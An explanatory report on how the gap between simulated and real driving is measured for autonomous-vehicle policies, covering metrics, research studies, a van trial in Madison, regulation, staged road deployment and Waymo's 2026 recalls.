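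The usual measures of how real and simulated images differ compare either single pairs or whole collections. The Fréchet inception distance, for example, compares two collections by the statistics of features that a trained network extracts from their images. Neither kind measures which differences matter for driving, nor does the realism score for OmniDreams's video. It is more useful to feed the policy real and simulated images of the same place and compare its commands.

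### Comparing one policy's driving

For a single policy, G(π) is the simulated score minus the road score. Performance retained after transfer is the ratio of the two:

retention = (score on the road) / (score in simulation).

A policy that succeeds in 90 percent of simulated drives and 72 percent of real ones has a gap of 18 points and retains 80 percent of its performance. Retention only makes sense for a score that cannot be negative, such as a success rate. The score itself has to be reported too, because a policy whose success rate falls from 10 to 9 percent retains 90 percent of its performance but fails in 91 percent of real drives.

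Average success rates can hide errors that cancel out. If the simulated car fails only in left turns and the real car fails equally often but only in right turns, their success rates are equal even though the simulator is wrong about every failure. Tests should therefore be paired, with each scenario run both in simulation and on the real car and the two outcomes compared.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran such pairs on a 1:16-scale car and a close simulation of it. Three lane-keeping networks, trained by imitation, drove round an 11 m track at walking pace. In normal conditions, all three completed 50 laps both in simulation and on the real track. The distributions of their steering commands did not differ significantly between the two, but the distributions of the cars' positions in the lane did, and the real car drove less smoothly. A comparison of the networks'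 outputs alone would not have shown these differences.

The team then disturbed the camera images with blur, noise, fog and other effects, and scored each lap by how badly and how early the car left the track. In 285 paired tests, the outcome was equally severe in 58 percent, worse on the real car in 27 percent and worse in simulation in 15 percent. The 58 percent includes many tests that both cars failed, so it doesn't show how reliable a simulated pass is. The real car failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed, or 29 percent.

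By contrast, adversarial images, which an attacker computes to mislead a particular network, did more harm in simulation than on the real car in 16 of 36 tests, and did more harm on the real car in none. A simulator can therefore underestimate one danger and overestimate another, so no single correction factor will fix both errors.

Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulator and the car. Their results therefore concern how well simulated tests predict failures of the same network design, not how well one set of weights transfers from the simulator to the car.

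They also found a way to save track time, by repeating on the track only those simulated passes in which the network's output had been unusually uncertain. These made up 42 of the 86 tests and included 21 of the 25 real failures. The paper reports the share missed as 5 percent, but that divides the 4 missed failures by all 86 tests, and as a share of the 25 failures it is 16 percent.

### Comparing the ranking of policies

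The sim-to-real correlation coefficient measures whether policies that score higher in simulation also score higher on the road. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ),

where xᵢ is policy i's score in simulation, yᵢ its score on the road, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, though not necessarily the line where the two scores are equal.

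*SimFoundry* (2026), a system that builds simulated scenes from video, pairs this with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this metric takes the largest difference in real-world score between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all policies. Zero means that the simulator ranked every pair correctly.

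An invented example shows how far ranking and accuracy can diverge. Four policies have these success rates:

| Policy | Road | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 96% | 55% |
| B | 66% | 90% | 52% |
| C | 55% | 82% | 70% |
| D | 48% | 74% | 63% |
| Average | 60% | 85.5% | 60% |
| Correlation with the road | | 0.995 | −0.74 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0 | 20 points |

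Simulator 1 overestimates every policy by 24 to 27 points but ranks them in the correct order. Simulator 2's errors average to zero, but a developer who relied on it would wrongly choose policy C over policy A. Simulator 1 is therefore better for choosing a policy, but its 96 percent result for policy A is no evidence that the policy is ready for the road.

A high correlation can also disappear once developers train policies against the simulator. Suppose a fifth policy exploits an error in simulator 1 and scores 99 percent there but 30 percent on the road. Adding it lowers the correlation from 0.995 to −0.04. A developer should therefore measure the correlation again after any change in how policies are trained, and include the newest policies.

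Simulators can also underestimate how well policies perform in reality. In *DREAM* (2026), success rates simulated in a reconstructed scene gave the correct ranking of three robot-arm policies on each of two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but most of those rates were 7 to 14 points too low. With only three policies, a random order would be right one time in six on each task.

### The Delft study

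*Sim-to-Sim-to-Real* (Buitenweg, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether a second simulator can predict transfer. Buitenweg used PPO to train 20 steering policies in CARLA at a constant speed. The policies differed in input (colour images, greyscale or segmentation), network size, cropping and whether the weather varied during training. Each policy then drove in Gym-Duckietown, a simple simulator that resembles the real test track, and steered a small robot in ten attempts at a lap of the real track.

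All eight colour-image policies completed every lap in CARLA, but on the robot they completed between 0 and 80 percent of laps. Because the CARLA scores do not vary, they could not help in choosing among the policies, and their correlation with the robot scores is undefined. In Gym-Duckietown the same policies scored between 18 and 75 percent, and these scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the robot scores. The correlation was 0.41 for greyscale policies and 0.89 for segmentation policies.

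These correlations are fragile. Leaving out the best colour-image policy lowers the correlation from 0.80 across eight policies to 0.53 across seven. The segmentation figure of 0.89 covers only four policies. Three completed five of ten real laps and the fourth completed six, so the correlation depends on a single lap. The evidence that Gym-Duckietown predicts the robot's performance is much weaker than the evidence that a perfect score in the training simulator is a poor guide to it.

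Training in the simulator that resembled the track did not guarantee transfer either. A colour-image policy trained in Gym-Duckietown completed 99 percent of laps in simulation and all ten on the robot, but its greyscale counterpart completed 84 percent in simulation and 10 percent on the robot. Buitenweg also compared the features the networks had learned and found that networks with similar features did not necessarily drive similarly.

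### Why open-loop scores mislead

The traditional open-loop score is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, so it counts every departure from the recording as an error, whether or not it is dangerous. KE:SAI, a research lab that runs a driving competition in AlpaSim with NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab, gives an example in *Making Progress Measurable* (2026). The recorded car drives at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h falls another 8.3 m behind every second and has an error of 18.75 m. A plan that swerves 1.8 m to the right and off the road has an error of only 0.90 m.

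Open-loop tests also miss bad habits. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a policy can predict the next few seconds well by keeping its current speed. Such a policy brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. In an open-loop test this mistake never leads to a crash, because the next frame comes from the recorded drive, in which the human driver has already slowed down.

As a compromise, *NAVSIM* (2024) simulates the planned path for a few seconds, without letting the policy replan, and scores it on collisions, road departures, progress and comfort. In a simplified version of this score, the slower plan in KE:SAI's example gets 0.70 and the swerve gets 0. The second version also tests recovery. It renders images in advance from positions beside the recorded path, and gives more weight to the positions the policy would probably reach.

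*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which describes the second version, reports that its scores for 83 planners correlate strongly with closed-loop results and require about a sixth as many simulation steps. The correlation of 0.90 between an improved open-loop score and CARLA results was based on only eight systems. Both comparisons used closed-loop results from simulators, so neither shows how well the scores predict driving on real roads.

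Gao and colleagues ran several camera-based policies on NAVSIM and on three closed-loop benchmarks with reconstructed scenes. The policies included DrivoR, which scores candidate paths, WA-JEPA, which uses a world model, and their own adaptation of openpilot, *Lao Siji*. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful:

| Policy | NAVSIM | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
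| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| KE:SAI's policy | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| *Lao Siji* | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| openpilot, as shipped | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

DrivoR has the best NAVSIM score but never ranks above third in closed loop. Unfamiliar images may explain part of this, because only KE:SAI's policy and *Lao Siji* had trained in AlpaSim's scenes. That explanation is weaker for HUGSIM, because none of the policies had trained there and DrivoR still came well behind. Gao and colleagues sensibly calculated no rank correlation from so few policies.

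The closed-loop benchmarks also rank policies differently. WA-JEPA is level with the leaders on HUGSIM but far behind them in AlpaSim. A developer who reports results from only one simulator can easily choose the more favorable one, even unintentionally.

### One policy on six benchmarks

In November 2026 KE:SAI released a policy that runs on six benchmarks with the same weights. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), it has 68 million parameters, uses only a front camera, and was trained by imitation on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, which took less than a day on eight GPUs. It did about as well on each benchmark as the best published policy trained under the same restrictions, and it beat NVIDIA's much larger Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. The KE:SAI scores in the table above may be for a different version, because Gao and colleagues say the one they tested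 was trained further in closed loop.

Testing a policy unchanged on six benchmarks is useful because it exposes shortcuts that a single benchmark rewards. For example, many benchmarks supply target points along the route, and a policy can learn to steer towards them even when one lies off the road. KE:SAI first trained the network without these points, then hid each of the three points 91 percent of the time, which left 75 percent of the training examples with none.

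The result is weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar simulators, because the training data included nuPlan recordings and AlpaSim's own training scenes, so at least some of the benchmarks resembled what the policy had trained on. Self-play policies provide a cleaner test. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that agents trained only on CARLA maps came close to the best published results on other planning benchmarks with no further training. These agents need no camera images, however, so the result doesn't measure the part of the gap that images cause. Success in several simulators is a good reason to start track tests, but it cannot reveal an error that all the simulators share.

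### Combining simulated and real drives

Published comparisons between a full-size car and its simulator are rare. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports one for a single driving policy and a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, which NVIDIA identifies as AlpaSim. At 138 junctions and 75 bends, the real car's distances from the nearest vehicle and from the lane centre had correlations above 0.9 with the simulated values.

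They used the simulator to sharpen the real measurement instead of replacing it:

estimate = (real average) + β · (simulated average over extra scenes − simulated average over the paired scenes).

Suppose the real car keeps an average distance of 10 m in the paired scenes and the simulated car keeps 11 m. In hundreds of extra scenes, the simulated car averages only 10 m, so the paired scenes were easier than usual. With β = 0.9, the estimate for the road falls to 10 − 0.9 × (11 − 10) = 9.1 m. A simulator that overstates every distance by the same amount does not affect the estimate, because the error cancels when one simulated average is subtracted from the other.

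The gain depends on the correlation ρ between paired real and simulated results. With n paired scenes and k extra simulated ones, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction of ρ²k/(k + n). At the junctions, ρ was 0.995 for the distance to other vehicles, and 138 paired scenes plus 781 simulated ones gave an average as precise as one from 807 real scenes. On a four-legged robot, ρ was only 0.07, and the simulator barely improved the estimate.

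The high correlation for the car was measured across scenes, not policies, so it does not show that AlpaSim would rank two policies correctly. The simulator also rebuilt drives that the same policy had made. In simulation, the policy will probably stay close to those recordings, where the simulator is most accurate. Luo and colleagues add that the method estimates averages and may miss the rare cases that matter most for safety.

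### What a number of trials can show

Suppose a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 road trials. That is a rate of 90 percent, the highest that Huang and colleagues report for their van. The Wilson formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate:

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

with p = 0.9, n = 20 and z = 1.96. The result is 0.836 ± 0.137, or about 70 to 97 percent. The policy may fail three times in a hundred or three times in ten. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval shrinks to between 85 and 93 percent.

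Comparing policies takes even more trials. If one policy succeeds 18 times out of 20 and another 15 times, the difference could easily be chance, because two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 40 percent of the time.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and representative of the driving in question. An interval calculated from twenty attempts at one turn on a dry afternoon doesn't apply to other turns or to rain. Simulated results need the same care. Gao and colleagues tested *Lao Siji* on 433 AlpaSim scenes and still treated differences below 0.034 as unresolved when they had trained only one copy of a policy.

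Rare events require far more driving. If a policy crashes λ times per million km on average, the chance of driving d million km without a crash is

e^(−λd).

To show with 95 percent confidence that the crash rate is below one per million km, a developer must test the car over a distance that a policy with λ = 1 would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing without a crash. Solving e^(−d) = 0.05 gives d = 3.0, so the car must drive three million km without a crash. If it crashes once, the requirement rises to 4.7 million km. Twenty test cars that each cover 50,000 km a year would need three years to drive three million km, and a major change to the policy would weaken the evidence collected before it.

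Simulated kilometres can replace missing road data only to the extent that the simulator produces crashes at the same rate as real driving, and confirming that requires the missing data. Simulation is more useful for testing known dangers one by one, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, where a few dozen track tests can check the simulated results.

### What regulators ask for

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It accepts virtual tests as evidence if the manufacturer shows that its simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their code and data are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the vehicle's intended operating conditions.

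The manufacturer has to document the tools' versions, input data, assumptions and limits. It also has to compare simulated with physical tests, using stated measures and accuracy requirements, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. These comparisons cover the data and one system's driving, but not the ranking of policies, because the authority is judging a single finished system.

The planned UN regulation on automated driving systems takes a similar approach. It combines a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with track tests, road tests and monitoring after approval. Manufacturers who rely on simulation must demonstrate its credibility. The UN's forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, scheduled the vote for June 2026. Countries then have about six months to object, so the regulation would not take effect before early 2027.

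Neither text sets a single correlation or maximum gap that every simulator must meet. The manufacturer has to propose and defend a threshold for each use, so it is important to fix the threshold before the tests.

### Questions to put to a claim of transfer

- Did the same weights drive in the simulator and on the vehicle, in matching scenarios?
- Was the "real" test on a full-size car in traffic, on a small robot, or in a second simulator?
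- How many trials were there, how many failed, and how often did a safety driver step in?
- Did the developer choose the measures and the pass mark before seeing the results?
- Had the policy trained in the test simulator or on the test scenes? *Lao Siji*'s training recordings, for example, overlap with 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes.
- How much did other software contribute? *Lao Siji* scores 0.908 in AlpaSim with a rule-based speed controller and 0.785 without it, about level with KE:SAI's policy.
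- If the claim is that the simulator predicts the road, how many policies support it, and did any of them drive badly?

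## Moving the policy to a real vehicle

Even a simulator that agrees well with track tests leaves out some faults of the actual car, such as a loose connector or a camera that drops frames. Developers therefore put a policy on the road in steps. Each step gives the policy more control or harder traffic, and the developer decides beforehand which results will stop it. A sensible order is:

| Step | Who controls the car | What should stop the step |
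|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | Nobody | Late or invalid commands, or too weak a response to a hazard |
| Shadow mode | A human driver | Commands that would have caused a crash the driver avoided |
| Closed track | The policy, with a safety driver | A collision with a test object, or a safety check that fails to stop the car |
| Public road at capped speed | The policy, with a safety driver | More interventions than the agreed limit, or one that nobody can explain |
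| Wider operation | The policy, eventually with nobody at the wheel | A new kind of dangerous failure, or an old one that returns after a fix |

### Replay and shadow mode

Replay means feeding recorded sensor data to the finished policy and logging its commands. Huang and colleagues did this with 287 camera frames before their policy drove the van. The policy's average speed command was 32.2 km/h on frames in which an object detector found a static obstacle, and 32.9 km/h on the other frames of that scene. With a pedestrian at a stop sign, the average fell from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h.

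The policy reacted in the right direction, which is all the team claims. But 30 km/h is far too fast near a pedestrian at a stop sign, so the replay gave little assurance that the van would stop. It also could not show whether the policy would have slowed further if it had been driving the van, because the recording continued regardless of what the policy commanded. A developer who wants to use replay as a pass/fail test should set a minimum response for each hazard before running it.

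In shadow mode, the policy receives live sensor data while a person drives, and its commands again go only to a log. This tests the car's real computer and cables, and it covers far more road than a track can. The developer looks for disagreements, such as when the driver braked hard and the policy would have kept its speed. Someone has to review these disagreements by hand because they don't always mean the policy is wrong; two good drivers can also disagree about when to overtake. Shadow mode is still an open-loop test, so it contains no situations that the policy's own mistakes would create.

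### The track and the first road drives

The policy first controls a real car on a closed track, where engineers can repeat the simulated scenarios and also cause faults on purpose, for example by unplugging the camera or sending an impossible steering command. If the car does not stop safely after one of these faults, it isn't ready for a public road, however well the policy drives.

A speed cap on the first public drives gives the safety driver more time to react. If a fault turns the front wheels of a van with a 3.67 m wheelbase five degrees too far, after one second the van is 21 cm off its path at 15 km/h, but 2.3 m off and in the next lane at 50 km/h. Each increase in the cap is a new test, because the car travels farther during every delay and needs to detect hazards from farther away.

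The usual measure of a policy at this stage is the number of interventions by the safety driver. The California DMV publishes reports of these interventions. Companies with testing permits in the state covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Intervention counts depend on how cautious the drivers are and how hard the roads are, so they are better for comparing two versions of a policy on one route than for comparing companies.

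Developers can also expand operation in stages. Before Waymo sold freeway rides to the public, its cars carried employees, journalists and other guests on freeways for more than a year, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The company also tested on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation.

### What a safety layer checks

A safety layer is a program that checks every command between the policy and the car's steering and brakes. On the van, Huang and colleagues gave its checks priority over the policy. The layer limited the speed to 15 km/h, the distance from the lane centre to 0.8 m and the change in steering from one step to the next. It applied the brakes if:

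- the policy's output was not a valid number;
- camera images stopped arriving, or the connection to the vehicle's control network failed;
- someone pressed the emergency stop;
- the van left a fixed area;
- the safety driver turned the steering wheel, after which the layer handed over control.

The published pseudocode also brakes for any obstacle within a set distance.

Such a layer helps most when it doesn't share the policy's errors. The check on lane position used the same camera-based map as the policy, and in CARLA those maps marked far too much area as road. If the map puts the lane in the wrong place, the policy steers the wrong way and the check still passes. The van had three lidar units and a radar that the policy did not use, and these would be better for checking its position and obstacles.

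The layer's emergency response, which was to straighten the wheels and brake fully, can also be dangerous at higher speeds. In a bend of 100 m radius, a vehicle that responds this way and brakes at 6 m/s² stops about 1 cm off its path from 15 km/h, but 1.3 m off from 50 km/h, which is enough to leave the lane. A faster vehicle needs a fallback that keeps steering while it brakes.

### Road tests from 2018 to 2024

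In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at the British company Wayve described one of the first road tests of reinforcement learning. They used a simulator to choose the training settings, then trained the policy from random weights on a small electric car. The reward was the distance driven before the safety driver took over.

On a 250 m stretch of private test road, random commands led to 34 interventions by the driver. A policy that used raw camera images needed one intervention after 35 training drives, while a policy that used a compressed version of each image needed none after 11 drives, or about 15 minutes. The reward for distance driven before a takeover is easy to compute on a real car, but it depends on the driver's judgement. If the driver intervenes late, the policy also earns reward for the dangerous metres before the takeover.

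Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues trained their policies in CARLA instead. Their *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, first published in 2019, describes policies that steered a full-size car using the image from one camera and a segmentation of that image. They used labelled real images only to train the segmentation network. They tested several versions on the real car to see how choices about perception, control and training affected the driving. This was early evidence that a policy trained in CARLA could drive a full-size car without further training on real roads.

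In the largest test, the learned controllers had the much narrower job of influencing only the cars' speed, while people steered. In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES put 100 cars on a motorway near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues trained the reinforcement learning controllers in a simulator based on recorded drives from the same motorway, as they describe in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024). The test provides no evidence about steering, junctions or pedestrians.

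Two other road tests, both published in 2022, also limited the task. Maramotti and colleagues ran their policy in an area of Parma without obstacles, and Voogd and colleagues tested theirs in a car park. In 2025, Delavari and colleagues listed transfer to real vehicles among the persistent problems of research with CARLA.

### Sim2Real-AD in simulation

Huang and colleagues' van project, Sim2Real-AD, tested a policy trained in CARLA on a street with obstacles and pedestrians. Before the road trials, the team measured in CARLA how much each change needed for the van reduced performance. The naive transfer in the last row gives the original policy camera-based maps without adaptation.

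| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route | Distance per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, exact maps | 0.57 | 0.20 | 187 m |
| Curvature and speed as outputs, exact maps | 0.37 | 0.30 | 118 m |
| Same outputs, camera-based maps, further training | 0.27 | 0.30 | 100 m |
| Naive transfer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 84 m |

Huang and colleagues present the increase in success rate from 0.20 to 0.27 as a relative gain of 35 percent. Each figure comes from 30 drives, so the adapted policy succeeded 8 times and the naive one 6 times. A difference of two drives could easily be chance, and the naive version had fewer collisions, so the simulated results do not show that the adaptation improved the policy's driving. The adaptation did make the policy produce outputs that the van's own controllers could carry out.

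The team applied the same procedure to policies trained with three rewards. Success fell from 0.63 to 0.20 with a hand-written reward, and from 0.40 to 0.20 with VLM-RL, which compares each scene with two fixed descriptions. The table above shows the figures for the third, DriveVLM-RL, which adds a larger model for reasoning about risk.

VLM-RL retained 50 percent of its success, slightly more than DriveVLM-RL's 47 percent. But DriveVLM-RL's crashes were less severe, with an average impact speed of 1.5 km/h compared with 5.8 km/h for VLM-RL, although both figures varied widely between runs.

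### The trials on the van

Huang and colleagues ran the DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL policies on an electric Ford E-Transit in Madison, Wisconsin, on 23 December 2025, without changing the weights after training in CARLA. Setting up the van took about 30 minutes, mostly to calibrate the camera and the speed controller. Driving the route by hand to record it took another five minutes. The policy received points along this route as input.

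The van's computer took 27 ms to process each image and produce a command, within the 50 ms available at 20 steps a second. A vision-language model that chose the actions directly took 580 ms on the same hardware. At 15 km/h, the van would have travelled 2.4 m before each new decision. Sim2Real-AD avoids this delay because it uses vision-language models only to compute rewards during training.

Each policy made 20 attempts at each of three tasks. An attempt failed if the safety driver had to prevent a collision or a traffic violation, or if the van took too long. The successes were:

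| Task | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a car whose speed varies | 18 | 14 |
| Drive around a static obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stop at a stop sign, in some cases with a pedestrian near the crossing | 15 | 2 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in 4 of DriveVLM-RL's attempts and 16 of VLM-RL's. The only other failures were one DriveVLM-RL attempt and two VLM-RL attempts in which the van stayed safe but did not finish. The team acknowledges that, with 20 attempts, the difference in car-following could be due to chance. The other two differences are too large for chance to explain.

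One of these two policies coped much better with obstacles and stop signs on these streets. Huang and colleagues conclude that the reward made the difference, because everything else was the same. But they tested only one trained copy of each policy on the vehicle. Two copies trained with the same reward can also differ, so we can't separate the effect of the reward from luck in training without testing several copies of each.

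During the trials, a separate program calculated and logged what each reward would have been, but it had no connection to the van's controls. DriveVLM-RL's reward dropped when an obstacle or a pedestrian came close, but the team is wrong to write that this drove the decision to go around or slow down. The policy may have learned in CARLA to avoid such scenes, but the logged reward does not test that.

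The safety layer also makes the stops harder to interpret. In the replay, the policy still requested 30 km/h near a pedestrian, but the van stopped in most of the stop-sign trials. Either the policy responded more strongly at close range or the layer's obstacle check did some of the braking. The results include the safety driver's interventions but not the layer's. Both policies had the same layer, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them, but it may have raised both scores.

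### How far the van results reach

Huang and colleagues warn that the van's success rates are not comparable with the 27 percent in CARLA. The simulated routes had dense traffic and signals, while the van had one short task at a time, on straight or gently curving single-lane roads. The adapted policy, like the original, failed in unfamiliar simulated towns, with a success rate of at most 0.10. The team therefore reads the trials as evidence that the policy can cope with a real camera and real controls, but not that it can handle unfamiliar streets.

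That reading is fair about the streets but somewhat too favorable about the controls. At walking to jogging pace on nearly straight roads, most differences between a van and CARLA's car hardly matter. The van's longer wheelbase makes it run wide in bends, but the roads had almost none. Braking at 3 m/s², the van needs 2.9 m to stop from 15 km/h but 32 m from 50 km/h, which is beyond the 20 m that its camera map covers. The trials tested the camera and the map-building software more thoroughly than the vehicle dynamics.

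The camera results are more convincing. The segmentation network produced usable maps in winter even though it had never trained on images from this van. Over a sequence of 163 real frames, the area marked as road overlapped by 94 percent on average from one frame to the next, so the map was steady. However, the team had no exact map of the real streets for comparison, so the map could have been steady but wrong.

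There is also no test of naive transfer on the van, using the simulator-trained policy without adaptation. That policy outputs steering as a fraction of CARLA's maximum angle, so engineers would have to rescale the output for the van, but they could then test the policy on a closed track. If it also completed most of these tasks, the easy scenes would explain the success better than the adaptation does. The evidence would also be much stronger with several trained copies, a second site and a few sharp bends.

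All the trials took place on one day, on two streets. The team rightly calls them a proof of concept. The policy needed the safety driver at one stop sign in five, so it is still far from ready for the next step.

### Reinforcement learning in commercial fleets

Companies publish little about how they train the policies in their cars. Xiaomi has run DriveRL on a small fleet and XPeng uses its world model for reinforcement learning, but neither company's report gives intervention or collision rates from the road. Comma.ai also used a simulator to train the steering policy it ships, but the policy learned by imitation.

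It is less clear what Waymo runs in its taxis. Lu and colleagues, researchers at Waymo and Google, combined imitation with reinforcement learning in 2022, but neither their paper nor Waymo's announcement of its World Model settles the question.

The Chinese industry seems to be moving in the same direction. The opinion column *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026) reports that Momenta promotes a "reinforcement learning world model" called R7, and that NIO and XPeng are investing in areas that include world models and closed-loop reinforcement learning. This is second-hand evidence of where the companies put their effort, and it doesn't show how well their cars drive.

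Several companies therefore use reinforcement learning in simulation during development, probably most often as a second stage after imitation learning. Its effect on road safety is unknown. To measure it, a company would have to publish intervention or crash rates for the same fleet with and without this training stage.

### Waymo's recall over flooded roads

Waymo combines extensive simulation with a great deal of real driving, so its fleet is a useful test of what simulation can miss. By May 2026, the company was providing more than half a million trips a week and had data from 170 million miles without a driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and recall the vehicles, even if the fix is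 only new software.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

In this case, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Two months earlier, Waymo had advertised a World Model that could generate a flooded cul-de-sac. Being able to generate a flood does not mean that the driving policy was trained on one, or on one on a faster road, where stopping in the lane is itself a risk. It also does not mean that the score used in training or testing favoured stopping.

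On the day of the incident, Waymo made its first remedy by changing its maps and weather rules to keep the cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. Restricting where and when the cars drive is a return to an earlier step, and it works even if no one knows how to correct the policy. The company was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

### Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes

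The second recall of 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

According to the report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a perception fault. The second resembles the problem of ranking rules in a reward function or rulebook, though it can also arise in hand-written planning software. The fix addressed both causes and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

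Twelve of the 13 events took place on two days. Such clustering is expected when every car runs the same software, because an unusual closure can mislead each car that reaches it. Confidence intervals and calculations of crash-free distance usually assume that failures are independent, so they overstate the certainty of a fleet's record.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but similar events followed. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets.

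A further recall followed on 19 November. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or an injury. If the fleet was still making the half a million trips a week reported in May, it made nearly three million trips in those 40 days, or about 260,000 per event. The event rate for freeway trips alone must be higher. At the overall rate, if events were independent, a developer who ran 100,000 representative test trips would have a 68 percent chance of encountering none.

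The two NHTSA reports don't name a training method or state whether the simulator included floods or closed lanes, so the recalls are not evidence for or against reinforcement learning. They do show that a company with one of the world's largest simulation programmes still discovered dangerous situations on public roads. Such a company can still have a good average safety record. The Los Angeles Times reports that, according to Waymo's own data, the company's cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians.

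### When a fix does not hold

Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. In September 2025, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a stopped bus, then drove on before the bus had folded away its stop sign. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers only software released on or after 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

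Training on a failure can also make other behaviour worse. 具身研习社 describes research from Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan on a "seesaw effect", in which safety training improves a driving model in some scenarios and degrades it in others. To address this, the researchers train on the most informative failures instead of as many as possible.

The same column describes World Engine, a system from the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Tsinghua that tries to make more use of each failure. It finds dangerous moments in driving logs, rebuilds them as interactive scenes and generates variations of the traffic. Developers can then use these scenes for closed-loop tests and reinforcement learning. For a scene with a closed lane, the variations could differ in cone spacing, traffic speed and the behaviour of the car in front.

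If a developer trains the policy on all the variations, however, none are left to test whether it has learned to recognise closures in general or only the ones it practised on. The developer should hold some back and repeat every earlier test after each update, including those for school buses and floods. Even then, the variations will cover only the changes someone thought to include. One of the November recalls followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

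California's ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the freeway problem. Meanwhile, the company continues its freeway tests with specialists at the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.
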